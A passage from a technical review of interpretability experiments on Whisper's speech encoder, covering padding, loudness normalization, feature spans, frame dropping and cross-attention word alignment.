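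None of these studies compared the speech frames with and without padding. Removing silence could change those frames through the encoder's attention, or it could leave them almost intact and only remove the later frames that the decoder would otherwise read. Lee and colleagues give an example where the decoder clearly matters. Their system sometimes adds a little padding to reach a standard input size, then prevents the decoder from reading it. When they let the decoder read the padding for one recording, without changing the encoder's output, the decoder began to favour different words after the tenth step.

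To separate the two routes, one could run the encoder with and without padding, and each time let the decoder read either all the frames or only the speech frames. When the encoder runs without padding, one would add separately computed frames of silence for the decoder to read in the all-frames case. If the transcript depends only on which frames the decoder can read, padding isn't changing the speech frames in a way that matters for transcription.

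### A learned sound in place of silence

Wang and colleagues replaced the padding with a half-second sound (8,000 samples, or 25 encoder frames) that they call a hush word, placed directly after the speech. They took the idea from an attack on Whisper in which a 0.64-second sound, played before the speech, makes the model write nothing. The hush word instead has to let Whisper write the whole transcript and then make it stop.

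The sound starts as random values, and training changes only those values while Whisper's own weights stay fixed. For a recording *x* and its correct transcript *y*, which includes a final token for the end of the text, training looks for the sound

*ĥ* = the *h* that maximizes *P*( *y* given *x* ⊕ *h* ),

where ⊕ means playing one after the other. In each step, the software appends the current sound to a recording, computes the probability that Whisper gives to each correct token, and adjusts the 8,000 values to raise those probabilities. Wang and colleagues trained one hush word each for Whisper base, small and medium. Longer sounds gave better results in training but not in use, because they led Whisper to repeat odd phrases after short recordings.

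On test recordings, the hush word shortened the input from 30 seconds to about 10, which cut the encoder's computation to a third without a major loss of accuracy. Using no padding raised the error rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. On LibriSpeech and TED talks, padding with five seconds of silence or white noise still gave an error rate 1 to 3 points higher than the hush word did. On FLEURS, a set of read sentences in many languages, two seconds of white noise worked about as well as the hush word.

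So Whisper can transcribe accurately without the full input length, as long as something else makes it stop. This suggests that 20 seconds of silence don't supply information needed to recognize the words. The speech frames may still depend on what follows them, because every speech frame can attend to the hush word, and the trained sound may work partly by changing those frames.

### Clip-wide loudness

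Loudness can affect distant parts of the clip before the encoder even starts. Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend*, write out the calculation. Let *P*(*m*, *b*) be the power in mel frame *m* and pitch band *b*. Whisper raises any power below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value and takes the logarithm:

*L*(*m*, *b*) = log₁₀ max( *P*(*m*, *b*), 10⁻¹⁰ ).

It then finds the largest value in the whole clip, *L*max, raises everything more than 8 units below it to that limit, and rescales the result:

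*F*(*m*, *b*) = ( max( *L*(*m*, *b*), *L*max − 8 ) + 4 ) / 4.

One unit of *L* is a factor of ten in power, or 10 dB, so the limit lies 80 dB below the loudest point. The 4s are constants, so the clip's maximum affects only the limit.

Suppose the loudest vowel in a clip has *L* = 0, which puts the limit at −8. If someone drops a pen near the microphone and the click reaches *L* = 2, which is 20 dB louder, the limit rises to −6 everywhere in the clip.

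| Part of the clip | *L* | *F* without the click | *F* with the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudest vowel | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Soft consonant | −4 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Breath between words | −6.5 | −0.625 | −0.500 |
| Faint room noise | −7.5 | −0.875 | −0.500 |
| Padding | −10 | −1.000 | −0.500 |

The click leaves the values for the vowel and the consonant unchanged but makes those for the breath, the room noise and the padding identical, even if it comes 20 seconds later. In a noisier recording, where nothing in the audio itself is more than 60 dB below the loudest vowel, the same click would change only the padding.

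The click affects the padding because the software adds padding before computing the spectrogram, as Mintlify's documentation shows. In a ten-second recording, 2,000 of the 3,000 mel frames are padding, and the click raises every band of those 2,000 frames by 0.5. Loud speech frames start out unchanged, but they can attend to silent frames that have changed.

In some systems the effect can reach further than 30 seconds. *Voxtral* accepts recordings of up to 40 minutes. It computes the spectrogram for the entire recording before cutting it into 30-second chunks, which the encoder processes separately. If it also takes Whisper's maximum over the entire recording, a slammed door in minute 35 can change the spectrogram of a quiet passage in minute 2, although no attention in the encoder connects them.

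Speech recognition doesn't depend on Whisper's clip-wide limit. Ahadzi and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper small on children's speech with a different way of measuring the energy in each band. The word error rate was 11.99% with the clip-wide limit and 11.95% when they instead adjusted each band using its average and spread within a moving three-second window. Using averages over the whole recording gave 11.47%, so information about overall loudness may help slightly.

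### Controls for truncation and shift experiments

If a truncation test removes the loudest sound in a recording, and the loudest remaining sound is 6 dB quieter, the limit falls by 0.6 units. After rescaling, values at the limit fall by 0.15, even in the part of the recording that the experimenter did not change. Computing *L*max once, from the original clip, and using it for both versions prevents this.

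A direct check is to compare the convolution outputs before the first encoder layer. They should be identical for every frame whose 65 ms of audio lies fully within the retained part. If they match, any difference at the encoder's output must come from the encoder layers. Sharon and colleagues applied a similar standard to their causal pass, requiring a frame's features to stay bit-identical as more audio arrives.

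The retained audio should also stay at its original time in a 30-second input, so that position and missing padding don't affect the comparison.

A shift test needs at least as much silence at the end of the clip as the length of the delay. If speech fills all 30 seconds, a five-second delay pushes five seconds of speech out of the input, and the test then measures the effect of lost context along with that of position. Only frames from the speech should be compared. Otherwise, in a five-second recording, five sixths of the comparisons would be between frames of padding.

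To check the software, one can delay the audio and move each frame's original position vector with it. The outputs should match the originals, apart from small effects at the edges of the clip. One can also change the position vectors without moving the audio, as Jeffries and colleagues did for unpadded recordings. *DiCoW* (2025), a version of Whisper that transcribes one chosen speaker in a conversation, does something similar. If that speaker talks for three frames, pauses for two and talks for two more, the frames get the positions 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5. Its developers introduced this because gaps in the numbering could make training unstable and lead to invented text.

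The distance *D*(*s*) also needs a baseline. Cho and colleagues compared neighbouring frames in five sizes of Whisper, using the same randomly chosen positions for each model, and a shift test could include such a comparison. If neighbouring speech frames are typically 0.40 apart and a half-second delay moves a frame by 0.05, the delay changes the frame much less than moving to the next frame, 20 ms later, does. If the delay instead moves the frame by 0.60, a truncation test that also changes the frame's position can't show much about context.

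## How much time one neuron, feature or frame represents

The truncation and shift tests compare whole frame vectors. A neuron or sparse autoencoder feature reduces each vector to a single number. That number may stay the same when the vector changes, or drop sharply when the vector changes only slightly, so features have to be measured separately.

### Three measurements for a feature

Let *a*(*t*) be the value of a feature at frame *t*, and let *p* be the frame where it peaks. The activation span is the time the feature spends at or above half its peak:

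span = 20 ms × the number of consecutive frames around *p* with *a*(*t*) ≥ *a*(*p*) / 2.

The lag is the time from the middle of the sound to the peak:

lag = 20 ms × *p* − midpoint of the sound.

The third measurement is the stretch of input that affects the feature's value. To find it, one applies the truncation test to *a*(*p*) instead of the whole vector and looks for the smallest window (*W* frames on each side) that keeps the change in value within some tolerance, such as 10%.

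In an invented example, a speaker says "summer", and the [m] lasts from 2,000 to 2,100 ms. A feature for "m" takes these values:

| Frame | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (ms) | 2,000 | 2,020 | 2,040 | 2,060 | 2,080 | 2,100 | 2,120 | 2,140 |
| Value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The peak is at frame 104, or 2,080 ms. The middle of the [m] is at 2,050 ms, so the peak lags it by 30 ms, or one and a half frames. Frames 102 to 105 are at or above 0.5, a span of four frames, or 80 ms.

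Suppose the value at frame 104 falls to 0.70 when only 10 frames on each side remain, to 0.85 with 25 frames and to 0.96 with 50. The smallest of these windows that keeps the value within the 10% tolerance is 50 frames on each side, which covers 65 + 40 × 50 = 2,065 ms of audio. The feature's value therefore depends on about two seconds of sound, although the feature is active for only 80 ms.

The span depends on the threshold. If "active" meant a value of at least 0.1, the same feature would have a span of eight frames, or 160 ms. The lag depends on which part of the sound is the reference point. A feature that responds to the burst of air at the end of a "p" would have a positive lag when measured from the middle of the sound, even if it responded instantly.

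For comparison, *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR* (2025) gives 80 to 120 ms as the length of English phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. That is four to six encoder frames. Since each frame already covers 65 ms of audio, a feature that follows a single phoneme should span roughly this length.

### What two-second clips can reveal

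*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* presents its evidence about neurons as audio for people to listen to and doesn't measure spans or lags. Reid searched 10,000 two-second clips for the highest activations of each neuron in Whisper tiny and made the audio louder around each peak. The clips total about five and a half hours, or a million encoder frames.

Reid labelled 40 neurons in the third layer, 23 of them with a single sound such as "m" or "th", eight with a group of alternatives such as "b/d", and six with a short sequence such as "st" or "air". The other three respond to noise or to a microphone switching on. Most labels therefore describe something that lasts about as long as one phoneme.

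Reid's three example neurons from the fourth layer include ones for "said" and "way/wait", which could suggest that neurons respond to longer sounds in later layers. The sparse autoencoder features don't show this pattern. The examples from the third layer are "an/in/on", "l" and the vowel in "time", while those from the fourth are "r", "n" and "p". The neuron that peaks during "said" could also be responding only to the vowel. Measuring the neuron's span would help distinguish the two, because "said" lasts several times as long as its vowel.

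The short clips limit what the labels can show. A neuron that peaks 1.2 seconds into a clip has only 1.2 seconds of audio before the peak and 0.8 seconds after it. If a neuron responded to "m" only when the speaker had asked a question five seconds earlier, none of the 10,000 clips could contain both, so the neuron might never reach its usual peak. A listener would then hear nothing in common among its strongest examples. Some of the ten neurons that Reid left unlabelled could be like this, or they could respond to something short that is hard to hear.

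A labeled neuron could also depend on a longer context. One could check this by placing the same clip at the same position in several longer recordings and comparing the neuron's values. Keshishian and colleagues did much the same with speech segments in DeepSpeech2.

### Sounds hidden below the peak

The ten strongest examples out of a million frames may not represent everything a neuron responds to. Reid also listened to examples at lower values and found that neuron 1 in the third layer responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to a hard "c" and a "g". Sadov repeated the test on neuron 1 and heard "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr". Sadov points out that these all sound somewhat like "j", so a lower value might mean lower certainty that the sound is a "j".

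Measuring a neuron's span only at its highest peaks can be misleading. A speaker can draw out an "s" for much longer than a "j", so a neuron that responds most strongly to "j" and moderately to "s" may have longer spans at moderate values than at its maximum.

Sadov also found that strong peaks in neuron 1 often have negative values on both sides, between −0.17 and −0.15, and took this as evidence that the neuron doesn't encode a sound in a simple linear way. But the GELU function would produce such dips by itself. Its formula is

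GELU(*x*) = *x* × Φ(*x*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The result is almost zero for strongly negative inputs, falls to its minimum of −0.17 at about *x* = −0.75, and rises from there. If a neuron's input climbs from −3 to 3 and then returns, the output goes from nearly 0 down to −0.17, up to 3, down to −0.17 again and back to nearly 0. The dips may therefore only show that the input rose and fell gradually, which one would expect when neighbouring frames share audio.

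The same formula helps explain Sadov's finding that the most negative values of the "m" neuron also occur at "m" sounds. An output near −0.17 requires a moderately negative input, as at the edge of an "m", whereas sounds quite unlike "m" could give a strongly negative input and so an output near zero.

### Short activations that need context

Some features are active only at a boundary or in a pause. In a sparse autoencoder with 200 entries trained on Whisper tiny, Sadov found a feature that responds to boundaries between words, even when no silence separates the words. In Whisper large-v3, Sadov found features for the start of speech after a silence, for silence before speech, and for noise at the start of a recording.

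A feature for silence before speech must use information that attention brought in from later frames, because a frame in the middle of the pause contains no speech. The feature's timing could show how far ahead those frames are, but Sadov's examples don't include this measurement. If the feature became active 300 ms before the first word, and only in pauses followed by speech, its context would have to extend nearly 300 ms forward. The feature for noise at the start of a recording may not need context from other frames, since the position vector already identifies the start.

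Another large-v3 feature responds to gaps between words where a comma would fit. When Sadov multiplied its value by 100, Whisper added many commas to the transcript. People place commas partly based on the words on either side, so this feature probably depends on more audio than the gap itself. It could instead respond to the speaker's intonation or the length of the pause, which would require much less context.

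### Features across a whole recording

Aparin and colleagues measured in two ways how often features in each layer of Whisper small are active in speech, music and other sounds. The frame-level frequency is the share of frames in which a feature is active, and the audio-level frequency is the share of recordings in which it is active at least once. They counted a feature as specialized in one type of sound if its frequency was clearly higher for that type than for the others.

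At the audio level, the share of features specialized in speech peaked at about 13% in the middle layers and fell to a few percent by layer 7. At the frame level, it rose from about 2% in layer 6 to 3.5% in layer 7. Aparin and colleagues suggest that some layers encode speech more locally, even though fewer of their features distinguish whole recordings of speech. Music features were much more common at the audio level, at roughly 20 to 28%, peaking around layer 5.

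Neither frequency measures how long a feature stays active. A feature that is active for a single frame in every recording has an audio-level frequency of 100%. A feature active in 150 of a clip's 1,500 frames could be active once for three seconds or 50 times for 60 ms each. The change between layers 6 and 7 is therefore consistent with shorter activations but doesn't prove that they occur.

Most features in these two layers are active in fewer than 10% of frames, which is almost inevitable given the sparse autoencoder's settings. The autoencoder allows about 50 active features per frame out of 6,144, so the average feature can be active in only 0.8% of frames, or about a quarter of a second in a 30-second clip. Raising the limit to 100 features per frame would double that average without any change to Whisper.

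The best evidence for brief features comes from individual sounds. Using 1,000 recordings of people reading aloud, Aparin and colleagues labeled a feature in the last layer with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames where the feature was active. In 92% of frames, at least one active feature had the correct label. This test is lenient because dozens of features are active at once and only one has to match. They also found single features for laughter in layers 1, 6 and 9, and features for sighs and sneezes in several of the first seven layers.

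Other properties, such as the speaker's accent, last for the whole recording. The researchers needed between 500 and 3,000 features to recognize one of five accents, and had to suppress about 2,000 to remove the accent information. They explain that an accent depends on many cues, including individual sounds and intonation. For such recording-level tests, they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the recording, so every feature could have been active only briefly even though the accent lasts throughout.

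The language and the presence of speech are similar cases. Almost any frame during a German sentence could contain evidence that the language is German, and a feature for German might stay active until the speaker stops. Playing only the audio at the feature's peak would mislead a listener, who would hear one particular word. Whisper also estimates whether a clip contains any speech. Aparin and colleagues shifted this estimate by adding a fixed vector built from 100 features, some of them linked to text Whisper invents for clips without speech.

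### Timing and automatic labels

To find features that mark the beginning or end of speech, Aparin and colleagues cut out one second of the spectrogram around each frame where a feature was active, then averaged the excerpts. Most of the sound energy comes after the centre of the average for a feature that marks a beginning, and before it for one that marks an end. They found such features in several layers of both Whisper and HuBERT. The averages could also be used to estimate a feature's lag, although they would be blurred if the lag varies.

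Another of their results suggests that some features peak late. In recordings of people listening to an audiobook, some features correlated with brain activity at almost zero delay, although the brain needs time to process sound. The researchers suggest that a feature may respond only at the end of a word or sound, because the encoder has access to the audio before and after each moment. The feature's delay would then partly offset the brain's. They did not measure the lag between these features and the sounds, so this explanation is untested.

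Automatic labelling can lose information about when a feature is active. Aparin and colleagues joined each feature's active frames into two-second pieces and had a captioning model describe them. If a feature is active for 60 ms at a time, each piece combines about 33 separate moments. A feature that responds to the syllable "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". The researchers attribute this to the lack of surrounding audio and to the captioning model, which was trained mostly on music and other sounds.

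*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses duration more directly, though so far only in language models. Each feature has a running state that accumulates its activations, and a learned coefficient λ sets how much of that state carries over from one token to the next. If the state is multiplied by λ at every step, it halves in one step when λ = 0.5 and in 69 steps when λ = 0.99, which would be 20 ms and 1.4 seconds in Whisper's encoder. Training such a network on Whisper would give an estimate of how long each feature persists, but not of how much audio it depends on.

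### Where a sound falls in its syllable

Research on syllables shows that Whisper's frames contain information about neighbouring sounds as well as their own. Shams, Gessinger and Carson-Berndsen (2024), in *Uncovering Syllable Constituents in the Self-Attention-Based Speech Representations of Whisper*, trained small classifiers on all six encoder layers of Whisper base. One classifier distinguished vowels, consonants and silence. Another identified whether a sound came before the vowel of its syllable (like the "p" in "pie"), was the vowel, or came after it (like the "p" in "up").

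The first classifier correctly identified more than 95% of each type of sound in every layer. All of Reid's listenable examples come from the third and fourth layers of Whisper tiny, but the first layer of Whisper base already contains clear information about speech sounds. That information may be harder to hear in single neurons.

Accuracy on syllable position rose from 91.1% after the first layer to 95.7% after the sixth. This is consistent with frames gaining information about their neighbours as they pass through the encoder, but it doesn't prove it, because English speakers also pronounce a "p" differently before and after a vowel. Shams and colleagues averaged all the frames of each phone before classifying it. The first and last of those frames share audio with the neighbouring sounds, so the averages contain some context before any attention acts. Averaging also hides how the information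 changes over the four to six frames of a phone.

The researchers then switched off one attention head at a time. In the first layer, four of the eight heads attend mostly to nearby frames, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy on syllable position to 65–72%. Three other heads respond to particular sounds wherever they occur, and removing any one of those left accuracy at 83–87%. The eighth head does some of both, and removing it reduced accuracy to 45%. Removing any single head in a later layer had a much smaller effect.

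These results suggest that a frame gets information about its position in the syllable mainly from close neighbours, very early in the encoder. The size of the drops is less certain, because Shams and colleagues tested the damaged frames with classifiers trained on intact ones. Some errors may have occurred because the damaged frames differed from the training frames, even if they still contained the information.

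### Dropping frames at regular intervals

Cho and colleagues tested whether each frame holds information about only its own 20 ms by keeping every *k*-th frame and deleting the others, without retraining Whisper. If each frame did, deleting frames would remove parts of words. They deleted frames either between the convolutions and the first encoder layer or between the last encoder layer and the decoder. The results below are for Whisper large on LibriTTS, which contains clean audiobook recordings.

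| Frames kept | Spacing | WER, frames dropped before the encoder layers | WER, frames dropped after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 ms | 4.31% | 4.31% |
| Every second | 40 ms | 4.63% | 4.30% |
| Every third | 60 ms | 16.20% | 4.69% |
| Every fourth | 80 ms | 72.34% | 5.47% |
| Every fifth | 100 ms | 105.4% | 10.66% |
| Every sixth | 120 ms | 109.3% | 29.56% |

Dropping two thirds of Whisper large's output frames has little effect on this task. Errors start to rise quickly when the remaining frames are about 100 ms apart, the typical length of a phoneme, so the decoder seems to need roughly one frame per speech sound. Dropping frames harms smaller models more. In Whisper tiny, keeping only every third output frame raised the error rate from 8.86% to 11.50%.

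The frames that remain must contain some information from the audio between them. At a spacing of 80 ms, 19% of the clip lies outside the 65 ms windows of the remaining frames, and at 120 ms, 46% does. Even at 120 ms, Whisper medium's error rate was 11.04%, up from 4.61% with all frames. The decoder can guess some missing sounds from the surrounding words, but that probably isn't enough to make up for losing nearly half the audio. The missing information is close to the remaining frames, since the middle of each gap is less than 30 ms from the nearest window.

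The much larger errors from dropping frames before the encoder layers have two possible causes. Cho and colleagues emphasize the overlap between frames. Neighboring windows share 25 ms when they are spaced 40 ms apart but only 5 ms at 60 ms, which leaves little redundancy. The other possible cause is position. In this version, the researchers deleted frames before adding the position vectors, so the remaining frames got consecutive positions. When they kept every third frame, the encoder received 500 frames of something like speech at three times its normal speed. Jeffries and colleagues found that an unfamiliar input length alone can cause the transcript to collapse. Giving each remaining frame its original position vector would separate the two causes.

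Background noise hardly affects how redundant the encoder's output frames are. Cho and colleagues added noise as loud as the speech to 200 recordings, which raised the error rate of Whisper large-v3 to 15.34%. Keeping only every second output frame raised it only to 16.19%, whereas dropping half the frames before the encoder layers raised it to 39.91%.

Deleting every second output frame raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate from 3.06% to 89.53%. The difference from Whisper comes at least partly from how the two systems produce text. In this version of wav2vec 2.0, each frame produces a letter or nothing, and a letter often appears in just one frame, so deleting that frame removes the letter. Whisper's decoder can get the same information from a neighbouring frame.

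Frames that are redundant for transcription may still matter for timing. Cho and colleagues halved the number of frames both before and after the encoder layers in three systems that answer questions about audio, then counted the correct answers that became wrong. Audio Flamingo 3 lost 23.9% of its correct answers about intonation and 15.6% of those about pauses, compared with 9.4% overall. Qwen2-Audio's losses on both kinds of question were also higher than its overall loss. The researchers say the same is true of all three systems, but their figures for LLaMA-Omni 2 are 20.0% for intonation and 19.4% for pauses, below its overall loss of 24.5%.

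### How similar neighbouring frames are

The score that Cho and colleagues used to compare neighbouring frames is centered kernel alignment (CKA). They collected randomly chosen frames in a table *X*, with one frame per row, and the frames *d* positions later in a table *Y*. After subtracting the average from each column, they computed

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ ),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If each frame consisted of one number, CKA would be the squared correlation. For three frames with values −1, 0 and 1, followed by neighbours with values −1, 1 and 0, the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25.

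With longer vectors, CKA ignores rotation. If every neighbour were the original vector turned by 90 degrees in the same direction, CKA would be one, even though no vector matched its neighbour. A high score therefore means that frames that differ from each other have neighbours that differ in the same way, but the decoder might still be unable to use a neighbour in place of the original.

| Distance in frames | Shared audio | Whisper large, before the encoder layers | Whisper large, output | Whisper tiny, output |
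|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 ms | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 25 ms | 0.950 | 0.763 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 5 ms | 0.925 | 0.724 | 0.738 |
| 4 | none | 0.905 | 0.713 | 0.736 |
| 5 | none | 0.893 | 0.710 | 0.739 |

Cho and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values between the two stages. Their evidence that the encoder spreads information over a wider neighbourhood therefore comes from the shapes of the curves. The curve declines steadily before the encoder layers but plateaus at the output.

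The plateau alone is weak support for this. If information spread only locally, similarity should still fall with distance, just more slowly, but in Whisper tiny it rises slightly between four and five frames. The speaker's voice, which all speech frames share, would explain a flat curve at least as well.

Padding could also produce a plateau. Cho and colleagues chose ten frames per recording from almost all 1,500 positions and do not mention excluding padding. In a six-second recording, four fifths of those positions are silence. Whether two frames are one position apart or five, if one is silent the other almost always is too, and if one contains speech the other usually does. If the encoder represents speech and silence very differently, that difference alone keeps CKA high at every distance. Repeating the measurement with only speech frames, at distances of up to several seconds, would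 show whether similarity eventually falls.

The experiments with deleted frames are better evidence for local spreading, because transcripts stay accurate even when the remaining frames' own windows don't cover all the audio. *Token Merging for Multilingual Speech Recognition* (2026) relies on a similar idea. It merges pairs of similar frames inside Whisper's encoder only if they are adjacent, because merging distant frames would combine unrelated sounds and disturb the order in which the decoder reads the frames.

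### Dropping frames early in the encoder

Instead of dropping frames at regular intervals, Xu, Sharify and colleagues (2025), in *Early Attentive Sparsification Accelerates Neural Speech Transcription*, kept the frames that received the most attention. For every frame *t*, they averaged the weights from all *T* frames and all *H* heads in the previous layer:

*I*(*t*) = (1 / *HT*) × Σ α(*i*, *t*), summed over heads and frames *i*.

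They then deleted the lowest-scoring frames, so the rest of the encoder and the decoder ran without them. In most models, they could remove 40 to 60% of frames in an early layer without retraining and lose less than 1% of accuracy. For example, removing 60% at the first layer of Whisper large-v3 raised the error rate from 1.51% to 1.81%. The remaining frames had already received their position vectors, so this method avoids the change of speed in the experiments by Cho and colleagues.

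However, the result may reveal little about speech frames. Xu and colleagues used 300 recordings from LibriSpeech's clean validation set, which average about seven seconds. Around three quarters of the 1,500 frames are therefore padding, and the method could remove 60% of frames without touching any speech. In a related test at the last encoder layer, Whisper tiny had an error rate of 6.6% with 70% of frames removed but 25.7% with 80% removed. One would expect the padding to run out and speech frames to be lost at about that point. The researchers also note that Whisper has trouble stopping when all the padding is gone.

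Their comparison with random deletion is more informative, since random deletion must remove speech as well as silence. Deleting a random half of the output frames raised the error rate of Whisper large-v3 from 1.51% to 3.22%, whereas Cho and colleagues found that deleting every second output frame had almost no effect on Whisper large. Random deletion probably does more harm because it leaves longer gaps. In seven seconds of speech, or 350 frames, it should leave five or six runs of at least five missing frames, each long enough to contain a whole phoneme. *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026) also found that deleting audio frames evenly works better than deleting them at random in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, two systems that combine an audio encoder with a language model. A missing frame does little harm if a nearby one survives, as one would expect if each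 frame mostly represents its own sound and those right next to it.

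## How the decoder reads words from encoder frames

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid removed continuous runs of encoder frames, up to a second long, so that most of the missing frames had no nearby frames left to compensate for them. Each time, a few words disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed the same.

### Overwriting a run of frames

The experiment changes the encoder's output but not the audio or the model's weights. Reid first ran the encoder of Whisper tiny on the *Hot Ones* clip and kept the 1,500 frames of the last layer. A second run, on an input that contained only padding, produced another 1,500 frames. Reid then copied a run of padding frames into the same positions in the clip's output:

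*h*(*t*) ← *h*pad(*t*) for *a* ≤ *t* < *b*.

The decoder generated a transcript from the altered frames. Each padding frame was copied into the same position it came from, so its position information was still correct.

| Frames overwritten | Time in the clip | Words lost | Text next to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 0 to 1 s | "hot ones" | starts at "The show where" |
| 150 to 174 | 3 to 3.5 s | "answer hot questions" | "celebrities while feeding" |

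The post describes the second case as the loss of "hot questions", but "answer" is missing from its transcript too.

The decoder did not fill either gap with plausible words. In a separate test, Reid gave the decoder only padding frames and a one-word prompt, and it favoured words that commonly follow the prompt. It could therefore have written something plausible after "celebrities". Instead it left an ungrammatical sentence, which suggests that the missing words had come from the frames rather than from the English patterns the decoder had learned.

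### Three words in half a second

The opening sentence has 14 words and lasts about five seconds, or 0.36 seconds per word. At that rate, "answer hot questions" would last about 1.1 seconds, more than twice as long as the overwritten stretch, so some frames from "answer" and "questions" were probably still intact. Neither word appeared, however.

Perhaps losing part of a word is enough to lose all of it. Or the padding frames may have looked like a pause, and the decoder skipped ahead to the next complete word, "while". The speaker may also have said the phrase unusually fast. Reid does not give the times of the individual words, so we can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right. One could move the 25-frame gap along the clip one frame at a time and record when each word disappears. If "answer" disappears even when the gap starts after the word has ended, the decoder needs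 frames from outside the word to write it.

Reid concludes that for each word the decoder attends to a small window of frames and uses only limited context from the rest. The experiment supports the first part, because the decoder needed the overwritten frames to transcribe "questions". Encoder attention could have copied information about the word into frames all over the clip, but the other 1,475 frames evidently contained no copy that the decoder could use.

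This doesn't show that frames 150 to 174 were sufficient. The decoder also had the rest of the clip and the words it had already written, and it may have needed both. One could test this by keeping those frames and overwriting everything else with padding. One could also give the decoder "The show where celebrities" as a prompt, so that it starts from the same text as before. If it then wrote "answer hot questions", half a second of frames would be enough. If it wrote only "hot", the other two words probably depended on frames outside that range. No one seems to have published this test for Whisper.

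Even a successful result would not show what audio those frames depend on, because the encoder computed them from the full clip. Finding that out requires changing the surrounding audio before running the encoder, as in a test of effective context.

Padding frames are also not a neutral replacement, because the decoder can still read them and they may act as evidence of silence. An alternative is to hide the frames. Lee and colleagues hide padding in their phone system by adding −100 to its cross-attention scores before the softmax, which reduces its weight to almost zero. A third method would be to overwrite the frames with speech from another recording. If the words disappeared with all three methods, it would be hard to attribute the loss to the padding. Reid's result comes from two gaps in one clip, with the smallest Whisper model.

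### Finding the heads that follow the speech

Cross-attention maps can show where the decoder reads, and making them doesn't require changing any frames. Each map has tokens down the side and encoder frames along the top. If a head follows the speech, its large weights form a staircase from the top left to the bottom right.

Most heads don't produce such a staircase. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) searched Whisper medium's 384 cross-attention heads for the one that best matched the true word times in each recording. The best match was one of the same 20 heads in 72% of recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences.

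OpenAI's software uses a fixed list of heads for each model. For Whisper tiny, the list contains six of the decoder's 24 heads, five of them in the last layer. Yeh and colleagues instead choose heads separately for each recording, without knowing the true times. They score each attention map *A* by adding the lengths of its rows and columns:

*s*(*A*) = Σ ‖row *k* of *A*‖ + Σ ‖column *t* of *A*‖,

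where the length ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A row with all its weight on one frame has a length of 1, while a row spread evenly over four frames has a length of 0.5. The row lengths therefore favour heads that concentrate on a short stretch of audio.

The column lengths give higher scores to heads that use different frames for different tokens. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first frame for each of four tokens. The four rows add 4 to the score, and the single used column adds √4 = 2, for a total of 6. A head that puts each token's weight on a different frame scores 4 + 4 = 8.

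The score is only a rough way to select heads. Averaging the ten highest-scoring heads gave good word times, but the highest-scoring head was not the best one in any TIMIT recording.

Some tokens have no clear place in the audio. Lee and colleagues plotted Whisper's cross-attention for selected tokens from one sentence, averaged over the heads in each layer. In the last decoder layer, the weights for content words peaked sharply within the time when the speaker said them. Earlier layers were less precise. The weights for a punctuation mark were spread across the recording.

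A larger test on 250 recordings, which used backward jumps in attention as a sign of invented text, showed the same difference. Ignoring punctuation reduced the share of unwanted detections from 67.4% to 19.2%, and also ignoring pieces of words reduced it to 9.9%. A comma can depend on the words on both sides, so the decoder may have no single moment to attend to when it writes one.

### From weights to word times

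The software averages the weights of the chosen heads, then normalizes the resulting table. *CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) divides each token's row by its vector length, so that a token with widely spread weights can still compete for frames. It leaves out punctuation because punctuation has no clear sound of its own.

The last step is dynamic time warping, which finds the path through the table with the largest total weight while keeping the tokens in order. Suppose a clip has six frames and its transcript has three tokens. The table shows the average weights, with the best running total in brackets.

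| Token | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Frame 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" | **0.5** (0.5) | **0.3** (0.8) | 0.1 (0.9) | 0.1 (1.0) | 0 (1.0) | 0 (1.0) |
| "chicken" | 0 | 0.1 (0.6) | **0.3** (1.1) | **0.5** (1.6) | 0.1 (1.7) | 0 (1.7) |
| "wings" | 0 | 0.4 | 0 (0.6) | 0 (1.1) | **0.2** (1.8) | **0.4** (2.2) |

All three rows have a length of 0.6, so normalizing them would not change the best path. Each step moves forward one frame and either stays with the same token or goes on to the next:

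*S*(*i*, *j*) = *w*(*i*, *j*) + max( *S*(*i*, *j* − 1), *S*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) ).

Here *w* is the weight of token *i* on frame *j*, and *S* is the running total. For "chicken" in frame 3, the path can come from "chicken" in frame 2, with a total of 0.6, or from "hot" in frame 2, with a total of 0.8. The second total is higher, so the new total is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. No path can reach the cells without a total.

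The best total in the last cell is 2.2. Tracing the choices backward from there assigns two frames to each token, shown in bold. At 20 ms per frame, "chicken" starts at 40 ms and ends at 80 ms. Choosing the largest weight in each frame separately would have assigned frame 2 to "wings", before "chicken" had been spoken. The path avoids this because it can't return to an earlier token.

Whisper's software also lets the path move to the next token without moving to the next frame, so neighbouring tokens can share a frame. It has no label for silence, so every frame must belong to a token. Pauses usually become part of the following word, because most of Whisper's tokens include the space before a word. Wagner and colleagues found that only 13% of the spaces in a large set of transcripts became separate tokens. For their model, CrisperWhisper, they gave spaces their own tokens, fine-tuned Whisper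 large-v2 with the new vocabulary, and divided up to 160 ms of each pause equally between the words on either side.

### How accurate the word times are

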